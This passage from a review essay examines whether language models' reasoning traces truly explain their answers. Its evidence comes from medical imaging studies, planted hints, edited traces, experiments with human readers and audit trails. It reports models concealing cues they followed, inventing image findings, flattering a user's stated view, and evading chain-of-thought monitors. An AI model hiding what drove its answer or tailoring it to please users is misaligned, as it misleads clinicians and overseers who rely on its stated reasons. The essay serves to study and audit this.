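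One possible reason is again redundancy, since the hint stays in the prompt when the trace is blocked, and a model that had reasoned openly about it can still follow it directly. Acknowledging a hint is also a questionable yardstick, because it reflects completeness, which Jia and colleagues themselves say is logically independent of necessity. They prefer gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each token. These require the model's weights, which a laboratory that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

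### Predicting the label on a changed input

The counterfactual test changes the material being classified rather than the trace. The ecologist uses the stated reason to predict how the model will label a changed photograph, then runs the model on it. If the stated reason for "hoverfly" is that the insect has one pair of wings, the model should label an otherwise identical insect with two pairs a bee. If it still answers "hoverfly", the stated reason does not accurately describe what the model does.

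This test suits classification because there are only a few possible labels, so each prediction is clearly right or wrong. It needs no access to the model's internals, and it also works on a rationale that the model wrote after the label, where deleting steps would be pointless. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) generalise the test to say that a model's descriptions of itself should agree with its behaviour on other inputs.

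The antennae and eyes alone may be enough to produce the label, so the ecologist should also change all three features together. If the label stays the same, none of the stated reasons explains it, and she might try changing the flower in the background.

Counterfactual Simulation Training (Hase and Potts, February 2026) turns this test into a training method in which a second model makes the predictions. When a prediction fails, the first model rewrites its trace, up to ten times, until the prediction succeeds. Training then makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

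The method worked very well with planted cues. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-driven answers that the second model could detect from the trace rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. Across the experiments with cues, a score that combines detection with the avoidance of false alarms improved by about 35 points. The training doesn't stop a model from following the cue, so the label is no better, but someone who reads the trace can see why the model chose it. In one example, a trained model first reasons that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to the user's view, and answers that it was fine.

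The gains were much smaller for ordinary changes, such as asking the same question about a different substance. The second model's accuracy on these rose by about 2 points. On the sentence task, reading the trace as well as the answer improved its predictions by only 1.5 points before training and 2.4 afterwards. Hase and Potts had deliberately kept changed questions that the two models answered differently, which made prediction hard. Still, the trace helped little on the changes that most resemble a new specimen or a new abstract.

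The method also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a note in a sample's file that reads "probably not a bee". The combined score rose only from 53% to 57% for cues that marked an option as incorrect, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer. Training on planted cues did not carry over to ordinary changes either, and it usually lowered accuracy by a point or two.

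### Quick labels and long derivations

Barez and colleagues conclude from such failures that a trace is not an explanation. They require an explanation to be sound, affect the conclusion and disclose every relevant cause, and they argue that traces often fail at least one of these requirements. They accept traces as a way for models and people to communicate, but want further tests before anyone treats them as evidence of how the model works. They counted 1,000 recent papers that used traces and found that 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI.

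In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*) took the more hopeful position that traces are informative when a model can't do the task without them. They argue that a model that has to work in writing will find it hard to keep the important part out of the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026) disputes in its title that necessity is enough to make monitoring reliable.

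Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a third description. They imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard whose memory is wiped every ten seconds, and who can add one word each time. The words on the board are everything that carries over. A language model is in a similar position:

S(k+1) = S(k) + M(S(k))

*S*(*k*) is the text so far, *M* is the model, and the plus sign means appending the model's next token. Levy and colleagues call the text "state", meaning stored information that the next step of a computation needs. They contrast it with a log, which records what has already happened. Different computations can leave the same state, so a reader can't be certain which one produced it.

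The paper's example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...). The program needs the earlier numbers to get 42, but a reader can't tell from them which formula it used. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores, write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract the 10 at the end. A reader who assumed the stored numbers were the Catalan numbers would be wrong. Similarly, a model could use words to mean something other than what they ordinarily mean. The example doesn't show that any model does this, but a paraphrase test is one way to look for it.

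For quick labelling, the evidence favours Barez and colleagues. When a model can identify a review's tone or recall a term at once, its label need not depend much on the reasoning it writes next. That reasoning can be sensible and true without affecting the label. Calling such a trace "state" overstates its role, because the model barely needs what is stored there.

The findings of METR and of Emmons and colleagues apply better to long derivations. The small models needed their subtraction steps, and DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard science questions emerged inside the model at about the same pace as in the text. An auditor has good reason to read such a trace closely, though Levy and colleagues' caution still applies. The answer may depend on intermediate results, like the fragments of structure that Chem-R drafted, rather than on the sentences that sound most like reasons.

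Recognising a clear artefact in a telescope image probably needs no derivation, while combining several pieces of evidence about a gene variant may. Whether a derivation is needed also depends on the model, since a large model can quickly label an item that a small model needs a long derivation to classify. A laboratory can get a rough idea of whether its labels depend on the trace by classifying the same items with the trace switched on and off. On telescope alerts, the gain in accuracy from turning thinking on implies that it changed more than a tenth of Claude Opus 4.7's labels, although the model wrote a short rationale before the label in both modes.

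The trace wasn't necessary for labels that stay the same, even if it contributed to them. It is most likely to contain part of the cause for labels that change more often than they do between identical runs. For those labels, the laboratory can then alter the steps, several at a time if they overlap, and see which ones restore the old label.

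## Medical images and questions: right answers with wrong or unused reasons

Physicians have graded the reasons that AI models give for a diagnosis, and other researchers have edited those reasons or planted cues to see whether the diagnosis changes. A model's reasons can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

### How physicians graded GPT-4V

In an early grading study, *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V on 207 Image Challenges, multiple-choice questions from a quiz that the *New England Journal of Medicine* runs for doctors. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and newer models have long since overtaken it. The researchers prompted it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer, so it wrote its reasons before the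 answer.

Nine physicians each answered the questions in their own specialty, then graded the three parts of GPT-4V's text separately, with the journal's official explanation for reference. GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians answered 77.8% correctly without looking anything up, which was not significantly different from GPT-4V's score, and 95.2% when they could look things up.

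Of GPT-4V's 169 right answers, 60 (35.5%) had a flaw in at least one part. By the published percentages, 46 had a flawed image description, 21 flawed reasoning and 15 flawed medical knowledge. A flaw could be an omission or a false statement. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause.

The physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws (rank correlation 0.917), and one of the nine found no flaws in the reasoning behind right answers. Every grader had the official explanation, so knowing the right answer was evidently not enough to notice a bad reason for it. But the correlation comes from nine people who each graded different questions, so some of it may reflect differences between specialties. Jin and colleagues claim only that the two abilities might be related.

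Anyone choosing auditors should still take the result seriously, because an auditor who is poor at diagnosis will miss flaws in the record. A laboratory could have each candidate diagnose some of the cases before seeing the model's answers, and disregard a low flaw count from anyone who does badly. High counts also need checking. When Jin and colleagues had a second physician grade 34 cases, the two physicians agreed only moderately on image descriptions (kappa 0.47), where the most flaws were reported, and better on reasoning (0.70).

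### Newer models, with and without the image

Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, tested models released in late 2025. For 94 questions from the 2025 exam, two radiologists rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer described the findings in the images. The researchers also asked the models the same questions without images, and with images from a different question.

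| | Right, with images | Right, text only | Right, with the wrong images | Findings rated 2.5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 72 | 65 | 13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 73 | 69 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 76 | 71 | 27 |

GPT-5.1 answered 75 questions correctly and 19 incorrectly, and 34 of its image descriptions were rated poor. Even if all 19 wrong answers had poor descriptions, at least 15 of the right answers did too. The same subtraction gives minimums of eight for Claude and two for Gemini 3 Pro. The problem has therefore persisted since GPT-4V, but these figures can't be used to measure how much it has shrunk, because they are only minimums and the rating scale differs from Jin and colleagues' grades. Across these three models and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most common fault in the poorly rated answers was describing a lesion that was not in the image.

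GPT-5.1 and Claude did almost as well without the images as with them. On a larger set of 327 questions, images raised accuracy by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 6.5 for Claude, while GPT-5.1's three-point gain was not statistically significant. The models could therefore get most of their right answers from the question and options alone, although the accompanying text may describe what the scan shows.

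Models also describe scans they have never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked questions about images without attaching any. The models they tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, the researchers calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with them

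Without images, four models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, on average. Guessing inflates this measure. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images would score 62.5% by guessing at random without them, because it would still be right half the time. Asadi and colleagues got a stronger result by training a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

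An expert who finds a description accurate therefore can't conclude that the model took it from the scan. Miki and colleagues concede the same about their own ratings, because a description generated from the question alone may be right by chance.

The same caution applies when experts use the text to explain a wrong answer, because the errors in the text are not necessarily the ones that led to the answer. In *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists used the text to sort 100 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 51% to faulty reasoning from correctly observed features, 27% to misread images, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing knowledge. But a model that writes down the right finding and the wrong diagnosis may never have used the finding. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) builds a similar classification of errors from reasoning traces, with examples from GPT-5.

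### Editing one detail in the reasoning

Testers can also edit a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. But a model may follow any text placed before its answer, whoever wrote it, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily show that the model relies on its own reasoning.

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations using LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two small open models for medical images. Each model answered 1,000 questions from VQA-RAD, a set of clinicians' questions about radiology images. The main results cover the roughly 500 questions per model that had a fixed choice of answers, mostly yes or no.

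Suppose a model is asked whether the heart is enlarged. It writes that the cardiac silhouette appears enlarged and answers "yes". GPT-4o-mini then changes one clinical detail in that text, in this case "enlarged" to "normal", and gives the answer the edited text implies, which is "no". The first model answers again from the edited text. A paraphrase that keeps every clinical fact serves as a control.

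Bhowal and colleagues gave the model the edited text in two ways. They either put it in the prompt as "Evidence" and told the model to rely on it alone, or put it in place of the model's own reasoning and had the model write only the answer. In further runs, they removed the instruction, attributed the same text to different sources, or replaced the scan with a grey rectangle.

| What the model received | Answers changed, LLaVA-Med | Answers changed, MedGemma |
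|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, as evidence | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Edited text, as evidence, with the order | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited text, as evidence, with the order and a grey image | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Edited text, as evidence, no order | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| Edited text, as "your own earlier finding", no order | 18.4% | 45.9% |
| Edited text, as a senior radiologist's note, no order | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| Edited text, as a medical student's note, no order | 25.3% | 42.5% |
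| Paraphrase, in place of the model's reasoning | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Edited text, in place of the model's reasoning | 76.2% | 61.6% |

The paraphrases changed few answers, so the edits worked through their clinical content. Removing the instruction lowered MedGemma's rate of changed answers by nine percentage points, so about a sixth of its changes came from following the instruction. Removing it made no significant difference to LLaVA-Med. MedGemma followed the student slightly less often than the senior radiologist, while LLaVA-Med followed both about equally often.

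LLaVA-Med switched to the answer that the edit implied in 73.5% of cases when the edited text replaced its reasoning, but in only 16.0% when the prompt called the same text "your own earlier finding". Pasting an old trace into a new prompt and asking the model whether it still agrees is therefore a different test from editing the reasoning in place.

Bhowal and colleagues consider the in-place edit the stronger test, because no label marks the text as somebody else's claim. Both models followed most of these edits, and the researchers conclude that "an auditor who reads the chain is reading the thing that produced the answer", which is more than the experiment establishes.

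They ran their controls for deference only in the evidence version. When the text replaced the model's reasoning, they did not vary the order, the source or the image, so a model that accepts any text in that position would get the same high score. Inserting reasoning about a different patient would have tested this. LLaVA-Med also didn't normally put its reasoning between the markers that the test used, so the position was somewhat artificial for that model.

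Much of the edited text also came close to stating the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged 11 words, and more than half of the edits to it reversed whether something was present or absent. If the text before the answer calls the heart normal, for example, the only consistent answer to whether the heart is abnormal is "no". LLaVA-Med's answers followed 86% of the edits to presence or absence, and MedGemma's followed 74%. For all other edits combined, the rates calculated from the published figures were about 55% for LLaVA-Med and 52% for MedGemma.

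When MedGemma was told to answer using only its own unedited reasoning as evidence, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8%. Some of its original answers probably depended on information in the scan that it had not written down.

When the models received the edited text as evidence, swapping left and right had the least effect of any kind of edit. It moved LLaVA-Med to the implied answer in one of 29 cases and MedGemma in 10 of 38. When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, the counts rose to 5 and 18, and MedGemma followed a smaller share of the edits to location and density. Bhowal and colleagues point out that mistakes about the side can lead to treatment at the wrong site. But GPT-4o-mini decided what each edit implied, and no radiologist checked its decisions. If the question was only whether a mass was present, a model would be right to keep its answer when an edit moved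 the mass from left to right.

### Three commercial models and a written hint

Most commercial services don't give users enough control to replace a model's reasoning with edited text. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) instead changed the questions they gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 100 text-only questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

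For the ablation test, each model gave up to five reasons and copied the passage in the question that supported each one. The researchers blacked out one passage at a time and asked again. Only 10–12% of these removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the answer often did not depend on the stated reasons. The test shows whether the answer depended on that passage, but it does not show whether it depended on the written step. Some facts also appeared twice. In one question about a baby, the researchers removed "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still said he had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections.

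Removals harmed answers more often than they improved them, although Afolabi and colleagues write the opposite. ChatGPT had 92 right answers and eight wrong ones. Removals spoiled 5% of the right answers (about 4.6) and rescued 31% of the wrong ones (about 2.5). The other two models also lost more answers than they gained. By the same calculation, Claude's accuracy fell by seven or eight points. This matches the paper's table, but the text gives a fall of one point.

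In the position test, the correct answer to all three worked examples was option B. The models rarely chose B when it was wrong (1–2% of cases), and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that position had little influence, but Gemini's results suggest otherwise. Gemini was right 80% of the time when the answer was B and 97% when it was another option, compared with 87% when the examples had no pattern. It may have been avoiding B after seeing it three times in a row. The researchers' measure counted only switches towards B, so it could not detect avoidance. None of Gemini's explanations mentioned position.

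The hint test added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B." When the hint was wrong, the models followed it in 74–85% of cases, and accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. A search for phrases such as "based on the hint" found that ChatGPT and Gemini never acknowledged the hint. Claude acknowledged it in 51 of 100 cases, but followed the wrong hint 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. Telling a model outright which answer is correct is close to giving it an instruction, so these rates are probably higher than a colleague's tentative guess would produce.

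A medical image can also contain a cue, such as a circle that someone has drawn around a lesion. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such cues in non-medical pictures. When marks in the picture pointed to a wrong answer, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave that answer for 44 of 50 pictures and mentioned the marks in only four of those cases. Adding a written hint for the same wrong answer raised the errors to 49. The model mentioned at least one cue in 43 of these, but the marks in only eight. Someone who counted any mention of a cue would have concluded that the explanations had become much more open, even though the model made more errors and still usually left out the marks.

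### Physicians and lay readers

Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten lay people rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Clear steps to take (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
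| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.65 | 4.20 |

Lay readers' trust is a poor guide to medical accuracy. The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT, but the lay readers trusted it only slightly more than Claude (3.98 against 3.91). The lay readers agreed that ChatGPT gave the clearest steps but found it the hardest to understand. Among ChatGPT's replies, those that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to follow.

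The prompt for these replies asked for a concise answer and no reasoning, so the physicians judged whether the advice was good, not what had produced it. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless present the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness.

### One ovarian cyst, three checks

One question in the Japanese exam shows scans of a woman who is 13 weeks pregnant and has a mass in her left ovary. The mass is an endometriotic cyst (one filled with old blood), but a nodule in its wall makes it look like cancer. All four models that Miki and colleagues tested chose the correct diagnosis, while two of the five newly qualified radiologists did not. But GPT-5.1 placed the mass on the right, and neither GPT-5.1 nor Claude mentioned the nodule. Gemini 3 Pro described the nodule and explained why it was probably harmless, citing the pregnancy, the nodule's smooth edge and the way water moved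 through the tissue.

Experts have graded this case, but nobody has run the other two checks on it, so the rest of this example is invented. Suppose model A writes, "The right ovary contains a cyst filled with old blood," and model B writes an account as good as Gemini 3 Pro's. Both give the right diagnosis.

A tester edits one detail in each text. In A's text, "old blood" becomes "fat", which would suggest a mature teratoma, a different kind of tumour. In B's text, the scan of water movement now suggests cancer. Paraphrasing the texts changes neither diagnosis. The tester then restores the original text and, in a separate run, adds a note to the request saying the referring doctor suspects a teratoma.

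| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | Poor: wrong side, no nodule | Good |
| Edited detail | Changes to teratoma | Keeps the original diagnosis |
| Planted note | Changes to teratoma, note not mentioned | Changes to teratoma, cites the note |

The radiologist prefers B's text, but A's does better on the editing test. Altering A's sentence about blood affected the diagnosis, but a surgeon who relied on A's text would look at the wrong ovary. The surgeon can rely on B's findings because a radiologist has checked them, but has no evidence that the detail about water movement affected the model's diagnosis.

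Each result of the edits has another possible explanation. B may have kept its diagnosis because the smooth edge and the pregnancy were enough to support it without the altered detail, so the tester should change all three at once. A may have switched because it accepts any text placed before the answer. To check this, the tester can insert reasoning about another patient's fractured wrist, with a conclusion that fits none of the options. If A still diagnoses an endometriotic cyst, it doesn't follow inserted text blindly, but it also didn't need the sentence about blood to reach that diagnosis.

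The referring doctor's opinion in the planted note influenced both models' answers. Readers can see this from B's answer but not from A's, even though A's written reasons passed the editing test. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore withhold the note from both models.

None of these checks establishes that either model used the scan. The tester has to run the question again with another patient's images to find that out. If model A still reports a blood-filled cyst in the right ovary, it probably inferred the cyst from the question and the list of options.

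## What people and models do when they read traces

The physicians who graded GPT-4V's reasons had the official explanation to refer to. Someone reading an audit record usually has no answer key, and the record is useful only if it improves their judgment.

A reader might use a trace to find an error in the reasoning, to decide whether to trust the label, or to explain to someone else how the model reached it. Researchers have tested the first two uses on people. They haven't tested the third, but they have tested whether readers can tell which steps mattered, which they would need to know to explain the label.

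### Finding a planted error

To measure how well readers find errors, researchers need traces with an error in a known place. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept 27 problems that it got right in all six. They then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces for nine of these problems.

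Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for errors. Each saw one problem in all six formats, in random order, with errors in some of them.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct traces | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority answer from several runs | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
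| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, filled in | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Participants in this study located nearly every planted error in the plain traces, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence that traces don't help people evaluate a model's output. Lim and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the formats people like aren't the ones they check best. That conclusion rests partly on small numbers, since 26% against 22% is 13 people against 11, and the lowest and highest false-alarm rates are consistent with two people and five. The gap between plain text and a plan in locating errors is much larger.

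The study also lacks a proper comparison with no trace, because a participant can't locate a faulty step in an answer that has no steps. The 95.5% is probably too high for an auditor, who reads one trace, because these participants could compare a faulty version with correct versions of the same solution.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) altered reasoning about 400 moral scenarios by adding contradictions, adding invented details or leaving something out. Neither people nor models reliably caught the omissions, which were also the most common fault in six models' unaltered reasoning. This fits the hint tests, where an undisclosed cue, unlike an error written into the trace, leaves nothing in the text for a reader to question.

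Models that review traces have a related weakness. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and Mackay (2026) gave reviewing models the correct answer along with the trace. The models then caught more of the traces that ended in a wrong answer, but there was no evidence that they caught more faulty steps in traces that ended in a correct one. When the supplied answer was false and contradicted a sound trace, they often flagged the trace and usually blamed a step in the middle. So a reviewing model can seem to check the reasoning when it is mostly comparing conclusions. In a British test reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame (November 2026), a reviewing model missed more violations when it received the full reasoning as well as the action log.

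### Deciding whether to accept an answer

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments on people. The team preregistered its methods and its prediction that traces would improve people's scores. The analysis covers 559 people, who each solved ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the US law school admission test, with an AI chat window beside the problems. One group saw only the model's answer, one saw a full trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer, and one saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

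The researchers chose problems on which the models scored five out of ten, so anyone who copied all the models' answers would get about half wrong.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

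Summaries raised trust but not scores. This is the least confounded result because both groups used GPT-5. People with full traces scored lowest but thought they had done as well as everyone else, so they overestimated their scores the most, by 2.44 problems.

The drop in the full-trace group is harder to interpret. GPT-5 doesn't release its full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model, for that group. They picked problems on which the two models scored the same, so the drop can't be put down to the smaller model getting more of them wrong. But participants could also ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have handled those worse. The full-trace group differed from the answer-only group in the length of the text, the model and the button, and any of these could have contributed.

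One possible explanation, based on participants' own accounts, is that the full-trace group copied the model more often. In that group, 35% said they mostly took their answers from the model and 21% said they worked out their own answer first and then compared, against 28% and 29% in the summary group. More copying would pull scores towards the model's five out of ten, and the full-trace group's average moved in that direction.

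Confidence was a poor guide to correctness in every group. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants were only about five to seven points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. If a laboratory's reviewers are similar, it would miss many errors by sending a second reader only the labels they feel unsure about.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), had different results. High school graduates judged answers to physics, chemistry and maths problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of which were wrong.

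| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted many more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. This conflicts with their abstract, where they call traces "persuasive but not informative" and write that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. With about 200 judgments per group, the 6.6-point gain in overall accuracy could still be due to chance. People who saw the arguments for and against were just as accurate and accepted fewer wrong answers, so those arguments are the better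 choice where a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection.

The abstract's warning fits another of their results better. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the real traces, which R1 wrote while solving the problems, and for 83% of the arguments in favour of the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered. Participants were more satisfied with the account from the model that hadn't solved the problem, which illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's point about plausibility.

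The rates also need adjusting before anyone applies them to a classifier. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and 42% of those that the full-trace readers accepted were wrong. Suppose that the same readers reviewed 1,000 labels from a classifier that is right 94% of the time, and behaved in the same way:

accepted and right = 0.75 × 940 = 705

accepted and wrong = 0.54 × 60 ≈ 32

About 4% of the accepted labels would be wrong, compared with 6% if nobody reviewed them. But the readers would have rejected 235 right labels along with the 28 wrong ones. People would probably reject fewer labels if they knew the classifier was good, but they might then also accept more wrong ones.

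Fernandes and colleagues, in the larger of the two studies, found that full traces were associated with worse performance, while Palod and colleagues found a slight improvement. The difference may come from how well the participants could do without help. Those in the larger study outperformed the model, so following it could make them less accurate. Those in the smaller study did little better than chance without help. In the smaller study, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the trace and 46.7% without it. People who said they already knew the answer did better without the trace (80.0% against 63.6%), but they made only a minority of the judgments.

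The source may help people check an AI's answer more than an explanation does. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers with either the source PDF alone or a model's explanation. Those with the explanation relied on the AI more and caught fewer of its errors. *PaperTrail* (2026) showed the evidence for each claim separately in answers about scholarly papers. This display lowered people's trust in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on its answers.

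*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested traces rewritten to be clearer and easier to verify. Readers found them more useful and easier to use, but didn't judge the answers more accurately.

### Telling which steps mattered

A biologist who tells a colleague that the model called an insect a hoverfly "because of its wings" is claiming that the step about wings mattered more than others. To make that claim from the trace alone, she must be able to recognise influential steps by reading them.

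Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether language models can do this. No people took part as judges. The researchers measured a step's importance by stopping the trace just before it and having the model finish 50 times, then doing the same just after it:

importance = p(original answer | text including the step) − p(original answer | text before the step)

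In one geometry problem, the trace contains two similar sentences in which the model appears to doubt its work. The first made no difference to the answer, but the second uncovered a sign error in a point's position and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it very likely changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, which used maths solutions by a small Qwen model, fewer than one step in 50 met this threshold. Four Qwen models of the same size or larger then read the solutions and rated each step's importance.

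The judges did poorly at predicting measured importance. The measurements are noisy, so even a perfect judge couldn't get full marks, and the researchers estimated the best achievable score by using half of the reruns to predict the result from the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but scored a ninth of that maximum on familiar sets of problems and a sixth of it on a new set.

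Training models for this task helped, mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In those solutions, 55–60% of the steps that the stronger trained models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with 8–16% in solutions that ended in a right answer. Du and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions may be easier because the decisive step is often the one that states the final answer. An auditor of a good classifier will mostly see right answers, where it was very hard to tell from the text which steps had mattered.

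A step can be useful even if it scores low in importance on this measure. If the model would write "2 × 9 = 18" on every attempt, that line changes no probabilities, although the answer may depend on it. The measure identifies the places where the outcome was still open. In a further test on moral dilemmas, 58% of traces had at least one such place, but only 15% did after the researchers added a cue to the prompt. The cue had usually settled the answer before the first step. In those cases, a reader who used the steps to explain the answer would be relying on text that hadn't changed it.

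People have done no better on a related task. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 graduates read reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written about school maths problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants had to pick the one of four earlier sentences whose deletion would change what the model wrote at that point. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A background in science or engineering made no difference. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

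The test is harder than it sounds. In one question, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the marked sentence states the length of each sprint. An ordinary reader would pick the earlier sentence that contains the number 60. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step, because without it the model opened its next sentence differently. The remark affected the order of the text, but the model could still have reached the same total without it. Levy and colleagues therefore show that people can't predict how a trace unfolds, but not that they misjudge what decided the answer. Even so, a scientist has reason not to write "the model chose this class because of step 3" unless she has altered step 3 and seen the class change.

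### Readers who know the field

These participants came mostly from university classes or online recruitment services, and they worked on puzzles, exam problems and moral scenarios. Almost none were scientists auditing work in their own field. An astronomer who has looked at thousands of difference images can reject a claim about a missing galaxy at a glance, so she may well catch errors these readers would miss. She may also lose more by following a trace, if the pattern among people who already knew the answer holds for experts.

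The studies that did use experts don't settle this. The astronomers rated explanations and the physicians counted flaws, but neither group judged comparable cases without the text to see whether it helped.

Asking reviewers to label each item before they see the model's reasons might protect their own judgment. Fernandes and colleagues recommend something similar, but they didn't test it separately. For one group, they hid the model's answer behind a button, partly to make people think first, and that group scored lowest. Those participants could already see the trace, so a laboratory that tries this should withhold both the trace and the model's label.

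A laboratory can run the missing comparison, between review with and without traces, on its own material. It needs items whose correct labels it knows, including plenty that the model got wrong, and it has to choose randomly which ones reviewers see with a trace. It should then count both the wrong labels reviewers accept and the right ones they reject, since a single accuracy figure would hide a shift from one error to the other. To detect a fall in accepted errors from 50% to 30% at conventional levels of significance and power, it would need about 90 wrong labels in each group. Gemini made roughly 210 errors on the MeerLICHT images, which would have been enough.

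## Recording what the system did

A reasoning trace can include the sentence "I searched the star catalogue and found no match" even if no search took place. If the software around the model runs the search, it can save the query, the time and the result, so an auditor can check that record instead of relying on the model's account.

Published research rarely records events of this kind. In *TRACE*, Muellerklein reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had accepted.

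### An audit trail of events and approvals

Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a language model from the choice of training data to daily use. Software writes the entries for technical events, such as the start of a training run, the result of an evaluation, a change to the prompt or a request to the model. People write the entries for decisions, such as an approval to use a new model version, a risk waiver that permits a limited departure from the normal controls, or an attestation that some condition holds, for example that a licence covers the data. Each of these entries records who made the decision, the reasons and the scope.

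All entries share these fields: an event number, the time, the system, the person or program responsible, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and two codes that help reveal later changes. An organisation can use these fields to set rules, such as requiring the trail to contain an approval for a model before it goes into use.

Suppose an observatory changes its prompt on a Tuesday, and on Friday an astronomer notices twice as many supernova labels as usual. The audit trail records when the prompt changed, both versions of it and who approved the new one, so she can find every label that came from the new prompt. Ojewale and colleagues concede that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, so she would have to run the same alerts with both prompts to find out whether the new one caused the increase.

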